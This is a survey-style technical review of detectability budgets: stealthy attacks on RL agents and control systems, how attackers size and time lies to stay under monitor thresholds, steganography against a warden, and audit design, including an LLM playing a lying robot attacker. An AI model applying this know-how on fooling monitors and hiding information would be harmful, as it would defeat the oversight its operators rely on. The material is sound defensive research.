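### Tests on four simulated machines

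Franzmeyer and colleagues presented the final version of this work at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Their four tasks are standard simulations: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pendulum (holding a pendulum upright), and Hopper and HalfCheetah (making legged robots move forward). The detector learns the normal dynamics from unattacked episodes and scores every step. A CUSUM rule, which keeps a running total of unusually high scores, raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers set that threshold to give false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes.

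The table compares illusory attacks with two earlier attacks, SA-MDP and MNP, which limit only the size of each change. It shows the agent's average return at a size limit of r = 0.2 on rescaled observations, with the share of episodes detected in brackets. The perfect attacks could make larger changes.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
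| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

MNP works only on CartPole, and the detector caught it there every time. At the smaller limit of r = 0.05, the detector still caught the earlier attacks in 76 to 100% of episodes.

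Concealment barely reduces the damage an attacker can do on CartPole but greatly reduces it on Hopper, where the perfect attack lowers the return by only 29%. The mirror-image method is one way to build a perfect attack, and others might do more damage.

Franzmeyer and colleagues account for detection by setting the attacker's score, the reduction in the agent's return, to zero in every episode with an alarm, as if the agent had switched to a safe fallback. On Hopper, SA-MDP lowers the return by about 1,720 points but avoids detection in only 4.4% of episodes. If it lowers the return equally in detected and undetected episodes, its average score is about 76 points, compared with 1,200 for the learned illusory attack.

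On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of 1,000 episodes under the learned illusory attack, although its 3.1% false alarm rate in normal operation would produce about 31 alarms. An operator who also watched for unusually low alarm counts could therefore notice this attack. The perfect attacks had detection rates of 2.9 to 3.1%, about the same as in normal operation.

Defences that make the policy itself more robust helped mainly against small changes. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the observations, improved the agent's performance under attack by an average of 61% at r = 0.05 but only 15% at r = 0.2. Training against an adversary improved it by 10% and 8%, respectively.

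### What people noticed

In a separate study, ten graduate students watched normal videos of CartPole and Pendulum. They then watched 42 short clips, some showing what an agent observed under attack, and marked any in which the system seemed different from the one in the normal videos.

| Clips | Marked as different |
|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% |
| Learned illusory attack | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 81.4% |
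| MNP (CartPole only) | 83.3% |

As detectors, the students had a false alarm rate α of 34%. Their miss rate β was 19% for SA-MDP attacks and 68% for illusory attacks. For illusory attacks, α + β is about 1.02, which is no better than guessing.

People may be able to tell illusory clips from normal ones, even though a statistical test found no significant difference between them. Each percentage for these clips is based on at most 120 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, the data would be compatible with people marking illusory clips about 10 percentage points more often than normal ones. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long, and an engineer who watches a machine for hours has far more evidence.

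### ε-stealthiness in control theory

Control engineers had already studied similar limits for machines described by known equations. In the model of Bai and colleagues, the attacker replaces the commands sent to a machine but does not alter its measurements. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level can reduce its false alarm rate faster than e^(−εk) over k steps. For well-behaved sequences, the average divergence per step, measured as D(attacked‖normal), is then at most ε. Illusory attacks use the reverse order.

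Bai and colleagues measure damage by the additional error in the controller's predictions. For a machine with one measured output, let v be the variance of the prediction errors as a multiple of its normal value. The attacker's limit is then

v − 1 − ln v ≤ 2ε

A budget of ε = 0.005 lets the attacker raise the variance by about 15%, and ε = 0.02 allows about 31%. For small budgets, quadrupling the divergence roughly doubles the increase. The best attack adds random noise to the commands, shaped so that the prediction errors remain independent and Gaussian but become larger. It reaches the limit exactly if the attacker can use the commands to produce any desired pattern of outputs. The attacker needs to know only the machine's equations and the intended commands.

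At ε = 0, this limit allows no additional error, whereas the perfect illusory attack on CartPole cuts the return from 500 to 30. The difference comes from what each attacker controls. In the model of Bai and colleagues, the measurements stay genuine, and the damage is prediction error that shows up in them. The model also excludes machines that can move in ways the measurements cannot reveal. An illusory attacker falsifies the observations themselves, so the agent can fail at its task without seeing any unusual data.

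*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) points out that a per-step limit on divergence lets the total grow in proportion to time, so a defender may eventually detect an attack that stays within the limit. The paper therefore caps the total divergence at ln(1/(1 − ε²)), however long the attack lasts. With ε = 0.1, the cap is about 0.01, and the attack can raise any detector's alarm probability by at most 0.1. An attack with a divergence of 0.001 per step would reach this cap after ten steps.

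The per-step figure is still useful for estimating how long an attack can last. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, assume that the defender wants to notice an attack soon after it begins while raising few false alarms. If T is the average number of steps between false alarms and I the average divergence per step, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

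ln(T)/I

when T is large. Suppose a program orders stock for a shop where daily demand has a standard deviation of 10 units, and an attacker cuts every order by 2. The next day's stock shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, which gives I = 0.02. A defender who accepts one false alarm in 1,000 days needs about 345 days to notice. If demand never varied, the same cut would be obvious the next morning. This illustrates an objection that Russo and Proutiere make to size limits, which ignore how the system responds to a change.

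They also show that an attacker generally benefits from choosing changes at random. If divergence is estimated cautiously rather than computed exactly, the best randomised attack is the solution to a linear program. In their inventory simulation, this attack took about three times as long to detect as a size-limited attack that did similar damage. A deterministic attack, which they found by subtracting a penalty for divergence, had a rate I of either about 0.56 or 0, depending on the penalty's weight, so an attacker with a budget between those values could not use its full budget with that method.

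KL divergence is a less exact measure of detectability for short attacks. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses it for nonlinear systems but warns that it may be unsuitable over a finite period. A small total divergence limits how well any detector can perform, however long the attack lasts, but two short attacks with equal divergence can differ in how easy they are to detect.

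### When the attacker has to learn the dynamics

Franzmeyer and colleagues give the attacker the simulator's exact rules of motion in their control tasks. A real attacker would usually have to learn these rules, and any mistake could show in the false observations. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who first listens to the system and then replaces its feedback with simulated states.

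Their agent has no model of the dynamics either. It has learned only Q(x, u), an estimate of the future reward from taking action u in state x. For each state and action it averages

Q(x, u) − r − γV(x′)

where r is the reward, x′ the next state, V(x′) the estimated value of the best action there, and γ a factor between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If no estimate in Q is off by more than e, this average eventually stays within (1 + γ)e during normal operation. Errors in the attacker's model push it further from zero. Let Φ be the smallest such push for any state and action. The detector is certain to work in the long run, without false alarms, when

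Φ > 2(1 + γ)e

With γ = 0.4 and e = 0.05, this test detects an attacker only if Φ exceeds 0.14. If the attacker is active only half the time, the average moves half as far, so Φ has to exceed 0.28. An attacker who knows the dynamics exactly has Φ = 0 and escapes this test.

The attacker's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its listening time. Rani and Franceschetti prove that for the agent to keep its advantage, its learning time must grow in direct proportion to the attacker's. The ratio between the two times depends on a factor of (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 at γ = 0.4 but about 4 million at γ = 0.99, a common setting for agents that plan far ahead. Simulations confirmed the linear growth, but only for an agent moving among 11 positions with γ = 0.4.

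*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) considers an attacker with even less information, who has only recordings of a robot task done safely and trains substitute models on them. It uses a cap on the change to each observed number as a proxy for concealment, so the attack does not have to reproduce the robot's normal dynamics.

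The agent can also act in ways that expose false data. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the controller chooses a command that maximises the KL divergence between the readings it expects if a given sensor is working normally and those it expects if someone has tampered with it. After a brief burst of cooling in the vaccine store, for example, a genuine thermometer would show the temperature falling, while a crude attack would keep reporting 5.0 °C. An attacker who simulates the store accurately would still pass this test.

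### Agents that see images

Agents that work from camera images or game screens are harder to deceive consistently, because every false frame has to look real and follow from the one before. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks do not scale to such images. They also argue that size-limited attacks barely change what an image shows, so defences that clean up the image can undo them. Their method, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model (an image generator that starts from noise and gradually removes it) to produce realistic frames that lead the agent to a bad action.

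One version, SHIFT-O, generates each frame from the true history. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians from a crossing and left the rest of the scene unchanged, but their sudden disappearance between frames may reveal the attack. SHIFT-I instead generates each frame from the false history, so the driving agent sees a consistent journey in which the car has already passed the crossing, but a single genuine image would expose the attack. Sun and colleagues know of no attack that fully changes the meaning of a scene while staying consistent with the earlier frames and close to the real view.

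In the Atari game Freeway, an undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. Against an agent protected by a denoising defence, the attacks gave these results:

| Attack | Score | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, largest change 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, largest change 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Image shifted by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

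SHIFT's frames also scored as the most realistic when measured with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs normal images well and unusual ones badly. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the attack used the same kind of network to help choose its frames.

SHIFT's standard of consistency is also looser than an illusory attack's. Sun and colleagues count a frame as consistent if it has any nonzero chance of following the earlier ones. Suppose one crossing in a hundred is normally empty, and an attacker shows the car ten empty crossings in a row. Each frame is possible, but if the crossings are independent, all ten would be empty in only one of 10²⁰ journeys. Under a limit on trajectory divergence, that improbability would count toward the attack's detectability.

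Other recent work on learned agents measures concealment in narrower ways. *CIVA* (2026) includes an "illusory" attack as a comparison, but its version penalises the distance between each false frame and a predicted clean one, without limiting how far the trajectory diverges. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses image similarity and two detectors of altered images. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) measures the largest change to an observation and also tests whether agents' actions look abnormal for the situation. The second check can reveal attacks that the deceived agent could not notice, because an observer with a genuine view of the scene may see that the agent's actions do not fit it, even if all the agent's own observations look normal.

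## Few large changes or many small ones

An attacker can use a detectability budget on a few large changes or many small ones. The better choice depends on how detectability grows with the size of a change. Under a KL budget with Gaussian noise, it grows so steeply that many small changes usually have a greater total effect. If the budget is measured in expected alarms, detectability levels off, because each check of a false record raises at most one alarm, regardless of the size of the change.

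### The exposure and damage of a single lie

In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, Anand and Pappas work out how an attacker can best use a budget of alarms against a team of robots mapping a grid of cells. Each cell has an unknown value between 0 and V. A robot that measures a cell gets the true value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and shares the result with its neighbours in a communication network. The attacker controls one robot and adds a false amount δ to some of its measurements. A neighbour can check a reported value by measuring the cell again, but that leaves it one fewer measurement for new cells.

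The neighbour raises an alarm if the two measurements differ by more than τ. For a false alarm rate α of 5%, τ is 2.77σ. Let p(δ) be the probability that a check of a lie of size δ raises an alarm. An honest record would raise one with probability α anyway, so a lie on a record with checking probability q adds

q·(p(δ) − α)

expected alarms. The damage depends on what happens to the record:

- If nobody checks it, the whole lie enters the map.
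- If a check raises no alarm, the team averages the two measurements, which halves the lie.
- If a check raises an alarm, the team drops the cell and the attacker gains nothing. The model does not count the missing cell as damage.

The expected damage is therefore

F(δ) = (1 − q)·f(δ) + q·(1 − p(δ))·h(δ)

where f(δ) is the average error that a full lie adds and h(δ) the average error that a halved one adds. For a large lie, f(δ) is about δ − 0.8σ, since noise alone would have caused an error of about 0.8σ. For a small lie, noise hides most of the effect, and f(δ) is only about 0.4δ²/σ.

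The linear program mentioned earlier, in which the attacker chooses the probability of each possible lie, is

maximise Σ average F(δ) subject to Σ q·average[p(δ) − α] ≤ ε

where the sums run over the attacker's records and the averages over the attacker's random choice of δ. The exchange rate of a lie is its damage divided by its exposure. Since both add up across records, no attack can do more damage than ε times the best exchange rate available, apart from lies on records that nobody will ever check.

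### Why medium-sized lies do worst

With α = 0.05 and V = 25σ, Anand and Pappas's formulas give these exchange rates, in units of σ per expected extra alarm:

| Size of lie δ | q = 0.35 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 15.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1σ | 13.7 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 4σ | 8.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 10σ | 18.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 25σ | 47.3 | 10.9 | 1.3 |

In every column, the best rate is at one end of the range. A lie of 4σ already has an 81% chance of raising an alarm if a neighbour checks it. At q = 0.35, it carries about four fifths of the exposure of a 25σ lie but does only a seventh of the damage. An attacker willing to accept that much exposure might as well tell the largest lie possible.

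A lie of very small size δ rarely changes the outcome of a check, but it also adds little error. Both effects shrink in proportion to δ², so their ratio approaches a nonzero constant.

When neighbours check almost every record, a large lie rarely reaches the map. At q = 0.95, only one in twenty survives, so small lies that usually pass a check are more effective. The rates at the two ends of the size range are equal at q ≈ 0.89. As q rises past that value, the worst attack changes from rare lies of the largest possible size to frequent small ones.

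The exchange rate omits some drawbacks of frequent small lies. Each lie uses so little of the budget that the attacker may run out of records before the budget is used up. Fourteen lies of 1σ at q = 0.95 would use 0.78 expected alarms and add less than 2σ of error in total. The formulas also omit the robots' second detector, a CUSUM rule meant to catch repeated small lies.

### How the ceiling depends on checking

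While rare, large lies are best, the exchange rate leads to a simple ceiling. If neighbours check every record with probability at least q, the damage is at most about

εV(1 − q)/((1 − α)q)

With ε = 1, V = 25σ and α = 0.05 as before, a full-sized lie at q = 0.35 does 0.65 × 25σ ≈ 16σ of damage on average and uses 0.35 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33 of the budget. The attacker can tell about three such lies, for a total of 49σ. At q = 0.7, each lie does 7.5σ of damage on average and uses 0.67 of the budget. The attacker can then tell one lie for certain and a second with a probability of 50%, for a total of 11σ. Doubling the checking probability cuts the damage by more than three quarters, because each lie uses twice as much budget and survives less than half as often.

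The attacker can lie about cells that another robot has already measured without using any of the budget, because it has seen the earlier value and can stay close enough to it to avoid an alarm. These lies need to be counted separately, but each can add at most about 1.65σ of error.

The ceiling rests on the assumptions that a neighbour's decision to check a record does not depend on the recorded value, and that at most one other robot measures the same cell. If robots checked extreme values more often, they would in effect be running another detector, which the attacker's budget does not cover.

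### Records that nobody will check

The exchange rate grows without limit as q approaches zero, so an attacker who can tell which records are least likely to be checked will lie on those. A lie on a record with q = 0 uses none of the attacker's budget, so it can add up to about 24σ of expected error even when that budget is zero.

In the robot team, such records appear near the end. Each robot can make only a fixed number of measurements, and every record names its author, so the attacker can count how many measurements its neighbours have left. Once they have none, nobody can check the attacker's reports. The checking probability, averaged over the whole task, might still look satisfactory.

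Anand and Pappas propose a deadline after which robots ignore new records, with some measurements held back for checks after it. Suppose each neighbour j reserves R_j checks and picks each one at random from at most E_j unchecked records. Every record of the attacker then has a checking probability of at least

q ≥ 1 − e^(−ΣR_j/E_j)

provided no robot outside the neighbourhood measures the cell first. If three neighbours reserve five checks each and have at most ten records to choose from, the sum is 1.5 and q is at least 0.78. With twenty records to choose from, the guarantee falls to 0.53. There is also a minimum reserve for any method of choosing. One check covers one record, so if the attacker can make ten late records, a checking probability of 0.7 on each requires at least seven reserved checks.

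Game theorists study this kind of problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone with a reason to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers how to use a limited number of inspections over time, and inspectors who announce a strategy and commit to it. A published deadline with reserved checks is a commitment of this kind. Anand and Pappas did not include it in their experiments.

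### Tests with scripted robots and language models

The experiments used four robots on a 6-by-6 grid, with ten episodes for each setting. Each robot could make 14 measurements. Nine per robot were enough to cover the grid, leaving five each for checks. Values ran from 0 to 100 and σ was 4, so the 49σ in the example above corresponds to about 195. The attacker followed a strategy based on the analysis.

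In one version, the honest robots followed a script that used exactly the five spare measurements for random checks. In the other, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, controlled each honest robot and decided how much to check. The table shows the total error the attacker added to the map. The bounds use the checking rate observed in each version and include the allowance for cells that another robot had already measured.

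| Budget ε | Scripted team: damage | Bound | Language-model team: damage | Bound at ε | Extra alarms caused | Bound at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | 84 | 20 | 23 | 0.43 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 122 | 59 | 36 | 0.83 | 55 |
| 1 | 118 | 216 | 65 | 89 | 1.37 | 118 |
| 2 | 278 | 582 | 99 | 150 | 3.83 | 279 |

Against the scripted team, damage stayed below the bound at every budget. Part of the gap arises because the bound counts every large lie as an error of 100, the full range. A record must be between 0 and 100, so a lie about a cell whose true value is 40 can be off by at most 60, and this maximum averages 75 over all cells. The attacker also had to estimate q as it went and could not save its lies for the least-checked records.

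The language-model robots checked about 60 to 70% of the attacker's records, compared with about 37% for the scripted team, and the damage was lower at every budget. At ε = 0.5, however, the damage was 59, above the bound of 36, because the attacker had exceeded its budget. Two robots sometimes checked the same lie and each raised an alarm, and the CUSUM rule raised further alarms that the attacker had not planned for. Anand and Pappas therefore compare the damage with the bound for the number of alarms the attack actually caused. That bound is 55, still slightly below 59, but the difference is well within the sampling error. The comparison is fair because the theory does not cover attackers who exceed their budget, but it is less useful for planning a defense, since nobody knows the number of alarms in advance.

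The same language model also played the attacker. Its instructions gave the alarm threshold, the budget and the alarms it had caused so far, but no strategy. It told about 12 lies per episode, at least 90% of them at the ends of the range. The theory predicts lies of this type, but the model did not ration them. It caused 10 to 12 extra alarms per episode whatever its budget, and did between 48 and 118 units of damage, with no trend across budgets. The attacker based on the analysis did 59 to 65 units of damage at the middle two budgets with no more than 1.4 extra alarms. A more capable model might manage its budget better, but the experiments did not test one.

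The honest robots checked extreme lies 68% of the time and honest records 62% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. This supports the assumption that checks do not depend on the recorded value, but it also means that the robots did not treat extreme values as suspicious. If true values are spread evenly and σ is 4, an honest robot records exactly 0 or exactly 100 in only about 3% of its measurements. Several such records from one robot would be suspicious even before anyone remeasured a cell, and the attacker's budget does not account for such a test.

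The number of checks also varied widely, from 1 to 13 per episode for a language-model robot given the same instructions every time, so its operator has to measure q rather than choose it. Checking also depends on the shape of the network. In a separate test with six scripted robots, the checking probability rose from 0.37 for a robot with one neighbour to 0.89 for a robot with four, which is about where small lies become the better choice.

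### A similar jump in steganography

*Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2007) describes a similar choice in hiding messages in pictures. The sender has many pictures of equal capacity and a message that fills a fixed share of their total capacity. The sender can put a little of the message in every picture or fill a few pictures completely. A warden looking for hidden messages uses a program that estimates, with random errors, how much each picture contains, and combines the estimates into one verdict.

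If the warden only counts how many pictures have a positive estimate, the best strategy is to fill a few pictures completely. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures and the message needs 1% of their total capacity. With estimation errors of the size Ker considered typical, spreading the message over every picture produces about 289 extra positive estimates. Filling ten pictures produces about five, well within the chance variation of about 16. A full picture adds no more to the count than any other picture with a positive estimate, just as a 25σ lie raises no more alarms than a 10σ lie.

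If the warden averages the estimates, the choice makes no difference, because the average depends only on the total hidden. If the warden uses a likelihood-ratio test, spreading the message is safest when it is very small, and filling a few pictures is safest when it is larger. In Ker's calculations, the best strategy switched directly from one extreme to the other, at messages of between 0.1% and 0.5% of the total capacity.

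Experiments on 14,000 photographs agreed with most of this theory. Ker could not test messages small enough for spreading to be the better strategy, because detecting them would have required more photographs than he had.

The switch between few large changes and many small ones depends on the checking probability in the robot problem, and on the size of the message and the warden's test in the hidden-message problem, so neither result supports a general preference for large or small changes. A warden who looked specifically for nearly full pictures would easily catch someone who concentrates the message in a few pictures, so an attacker has to know or guess how the defender combines evidence.

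### Choosing when to attack

An attacker also has to make a budget last over time. *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation* (Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) studies a sensor that reports to a distant computer. The sensor predicts each measurement from the previous ones and transmits only the prediction error, z. The computer adds a fixed fraction of z to its own estimate. An attacker on the link reverses the sign of z, but can do this to only a fixed share of the messages.

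Reversing the sign of z leaves its size unchanged, so the alarm rate of any detector that uses only sizes stays the same. The reversal moves the computer's estimate the wrong way by an amount proportional to z, which adds a squared error proportional to z². One reversal of a signal of size 10 therefore does as much damage as a hundred reversals of signals of size 1. The attacker does the most damage by tampering whenever the size of z exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the attacks do not exceed the permitted share.

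In simulations with Gaussian noise, attacking the largest 2% of signals raised the computer's mean squared error to 1.75 times its normal value, and attacking half of all messages raised it to 5.75 times. The largest 2% thus accounted for about a sixth of the added error. When the sensor noise included occasional outliers, the largest 2% of signals made up about 35% of the total z², so a few well-timed attacks were even more effective.

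### Correlation reveals the timing

Attacking only the largest signals can create a detectable pattern in the order of the signs. Successive prediction errors are normally uncorrelated. With Gaussian noise they are also independent, so reversing some of them is undetectable. When the noise has outliers, the size of an error affects whether the next one is likely to have the same sign. After a freak reading, the sensor's estimate moves too far, so the next error tends to have the opposite sign. After an ordinary reading, the estimate doesn't move far enough, so the next error tends to have the same sign. These tendencies cancel over all pairs, but an attacker who reverses only the largest signals turns many of the opposite-sign pairs into same-sign pairs, which makes the stream correlated.

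*When Stealth Requires Memory*, by the same three researchers, adds a limit on this correlation. This limit is the detectability budget, whereas the permitted share of messages is a limit on resources. An attacker who chooses messages at random satisfies even the strictest correlation limit, but captures only 2% of the total z² with 2% of the messages.

The attacker can do much better by grouping attacks in time. Take successive signals of 3 and −2, whose product is −6. Reversing one makes the product 6, but reversing both leaves it at −6. Attacks therefore change the correlation only through pairs with exactly one reversed signal. A hundred isolated attacks create 200 such pairs, whereas 25 runs of four attacks create only 50.

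The damage depends on which signals the attacker reverses, and the exposure depends on how the attacks are arranged in time. A fixed threshold on the current signal determines both. If that rule breaks the correlation limit, the best schedule must also account for earlier signals and attacks. The researchers prove that this schedule compares z² with a threshold that shifts according to this history. With Gaussian noise the shift is zero, so the fixed threshold is best.

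The proof gives the form of the best schedule but not a way to compute it, partly because the exact correction depends on signals that have not arrived yet. The researchers tested a simpler rule that lowers the threshold for a limited time after each attack, so that attacks form short runs. The table compares this rule with the fixed threshold on simulated data with outliers. A monitor measured the correlation between neighbouring signals in windows of 5,000 messages, with a false alarm rate α of 1%.

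| Share of messages attacked | Share of z² captured, fixed threshold | Share of z² captured, with memory | Detected, fixed threshold | Detected, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 35% | 29.4% | 100% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 48.0% | 45.5% | 36.9% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 60.7% | 48.5% | 25.5% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 76.1% | 62.6% | 85.8% | 9.2% |

Across all the shares tested, the rule with memory kept 80 to 96% of the damage and reduced the monitor's detection rate by a factor of 2.3 to 71. The advantage was largest at 2%, where the monitor's detection rate was barely above its false alarm rate. Choosing the moments partly at random worked much worse. With enough randomness to hide a 2% attack from the monitor, this method captured only 2.9% of the total of z².

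The detection rates apply to a single window. If a monitor detects 9.2% of windows in which an attacker tampers with 20% of messages, it has a 62% chance of raising at least one alarm over ten such windows, assuming they are independent, compared with about 10% over ten windows of normal operation. The published figures also use the settings with the lowest exposure for each share of messages tampered with, and the attacker would have to find those settings in advance.

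On recorded data from a heavy truck, the rule reduced the correlation by a factor of 1.3 to 4.4 and kept 88 to 100% of the captured share of z². The recordings were too short to show how often a monitor would have detected the attack.

These results assume a linear system that transmits one number at a time. They also assume that the attacker can read each message before deciding whether to alter it, and that the network carries the prediction error instead of the raw measurement. The corrupted estimate never influences the machine. If the computer used it to steer, the machine would respond to the attack and later signals would change. "Damage" in the comparison means the captured share of z², which is an exact guide to the added error only when signs do not depend on sizes. In simulations with outliers, Mairaj ud din and colleagues found that this share overestimated the added error by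 5 to 31%.

*Lie Rarely, Lie Big* and *When Stealth Requires Memory* are preprints from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs or repeat the experiments.

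## What detectability budgets imply for audits and anomaly detection

Designers usually judge a detector by the share of known attacks it catches at a given false alarm rate α. This share is a poor guide to how well the detector handles attackers who adapt, so a better measure is the most damage an attacker can do undetected. Two detectors with the same α can differ widely on this measure, even if both catch every attack in the designers' tests.

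### Measuring what a detector lets through

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, developed this measure for industrial plants. Their detectors predict each sensor reading from a model of the physical process and compare it with the actual reading. The difference is the residual. A stateless test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds τ. A stateful test, such as the CUSUM rule, keeps a running total S:

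S_new = max(0, S_old + |residual| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when the total S exceeds its own threshold τ. The allowance b is slightly larger than the average size of a normal residual, so S stays near zero unless large residuals persist.

Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on a room-sized water treatment plant. A pump adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. In one attack, false sensor readings kept the pump running, and both tests caught it. In another, the pump kept running despite commands to stop but reported that it had stopped, and only the stateful test caught that. The stateful test also caught several random attacks, so a conventional evaluation would have put its detection rate at 100%.

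Urbina and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold τ, and always keeps the score just below τ. If the operator lowers τ, the attacker switches to a milder attack. The detection rate is zero at every threshold, so the usual graph of detection rate against false alarm rate is useless. They instead plotted the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

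The stateful test is better by this measure. An attacker can add an error of τ to every reading under a stateless test, but under CUSUM can add τ + b only once and b to each later reading. Suppose normal residuals are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors accumulate, as they do when someone misreports the level of a filling tank. A stateless threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about every 370 readings and allows a total error of 300 over 100 readings. A CUSUM test with b = 1 and a threshold of about 4 gives false alarms about as often but allows a total error of only 104.

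In the pH experiment, an informed attacker facing the stateful test with a linear model could get the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. With the most complex nonlinear model, the attacker needed more than five minutes. No model could prevent this indefinitely, so a better model mainly gives operators more time to discover the attack by other means.

The second experiment used a tank that stops filling when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres and overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause a spill, an attacker has to hide more than 0.3 metres of water. The stateless test allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. A stateful test with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms prevented large spills. That average comes from eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms, so the true interval could easily be half or twice as long.

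These attacks may also understate the worst case. The attacker greedily chooses the largest permitted error at each step, which may not be the best plan for the whole attack. The attacks also never raise an alarm, and an attacker allowed one or two alarms could do more damage.

The damage an attack can do depends on the controller as well as the detector. In simulations by Urbina and colleagues, a controller that corrects persistent errors limited what an attacker could do by tampering with commands. They simulated the attack because switching real pumps on and off fast enough to hide it would have broken the pumps. They recommend measuring false alarms, which simulations predict least reliably, on data from working plants.

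Records of past attacks can't replace this kind of analysis. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by its knowledge, capabilities and goals. They prove that, for linear models, a defender who has observed an attack and knows two of these cannot deduce the third, because some value of the third would always make the observed attack the best choice. A defender who catches a small change therefore can't tell whether the attacker was unable to make a larger one or didn't want to. Records of past attacks still help defend against further attacks of the same kind. In Choi and colleagues' tests, defences based on a plausible reconstruction of the attacker gave about 90 to 100% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of the real attacker.

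### Base rates and second-stage review

When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 input in 100,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate α of 1%. Every 100,000 inputs will then produce, on average, 0.9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real. Judging alarms without considering how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy.

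| Attacks caught | False alarm rate α | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 1,112 |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 1,001 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 112 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 1 in 21 |

Catching every attack would barely improve the first figure, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would improve it about tenfold. Raising the threshold τ is the obvious way to cut false alarms, but it also lets a stealthy attacker do more without triggering an alarm. In the first row, investigating the alarms is worthwhile only if stopping an attack saves more than the cost of about 1,100 reviews.

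An operator can keep τ low by passing the detector's alarms to a slower, more accurate second stage. If this stage also catches 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, 0.81 real alarms and 10 false ones remain per 100,000 inputs. About 1 confirmed alarm in 13 is then real, and the two stages together still catch 81% of attacks. This assumes that the two stages make independent errors. A reviewer who relies on the same features as the detector will tend to repeat its mistakes and confirm more than 1% of the false alarms.

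The number of available reviewers also affects the attacker's chance of being caught. If they can investigate only 100 of the 1,000 alarms, chosen at random, each attack's chance of being caught falls from 90% to 9%, even though τ has not changed. An operator estimating the worst-case undetected damage should therefore count only the alarms that somebody investigates.

Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the time between false alarms rather than a false-alarm percentage. The percentage depends on how often the detector makes a decision, and a stateful detector can wait for more readings before deciding. The time between false alarms also makes the operator's workload clear, but it does not by itself solve the base-rate problem. With one false alarm an hour and one attack a year, an operator would still have to investigate almost 8,800 false alarms for each real attack.

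### Random audits

An anomaly detector examines everything and flags what looks odd. A random audit instead checks a few actions thoroughly, whether or not they look suspicious, so an attacker can't avoid it by making an action look ordinary. If a share a of actions is malicious and every check of a malicious action succeeds, the formula for repeated attempts gives the probability that n checks find at least one:

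1 − (1 − a)^n

If 1% of actions are malicious, a 99% chance of detection requires 459 random checks, however many actions there are in total. If 0.1% are malicious, it takes 4,603 checks, and if 1 in 100,000 is, about 460,500. Random audits therefore work well against attackers who have to act often, but they need far more checks to find rare attacks.

The same formula gives the limit for an attacker who accepts a total detection probability of ε:

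a ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/n)

With 459 checks and ε = 10%, the attacker can make up to about 23 in 100,000 actions malicious. Doubling the number of checks roughly halves this rate. If each malicious action does a similar amount of harm, the limit on their number also limits the undetected damage. If one action can cause a disaster, a low rate is not enough, and the operator has to check every action of that type.

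*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) applies this reasoning to a registry that decides which AI agents may contact each other. An attacker who takes over the registry might admit unverified users or ignore an order to revoke an agent. To catch this, users make test requests whose correct answers they already know. For example, an auditor registers two agents that are forbidden to communicate and checks that the registry keeps them apart.

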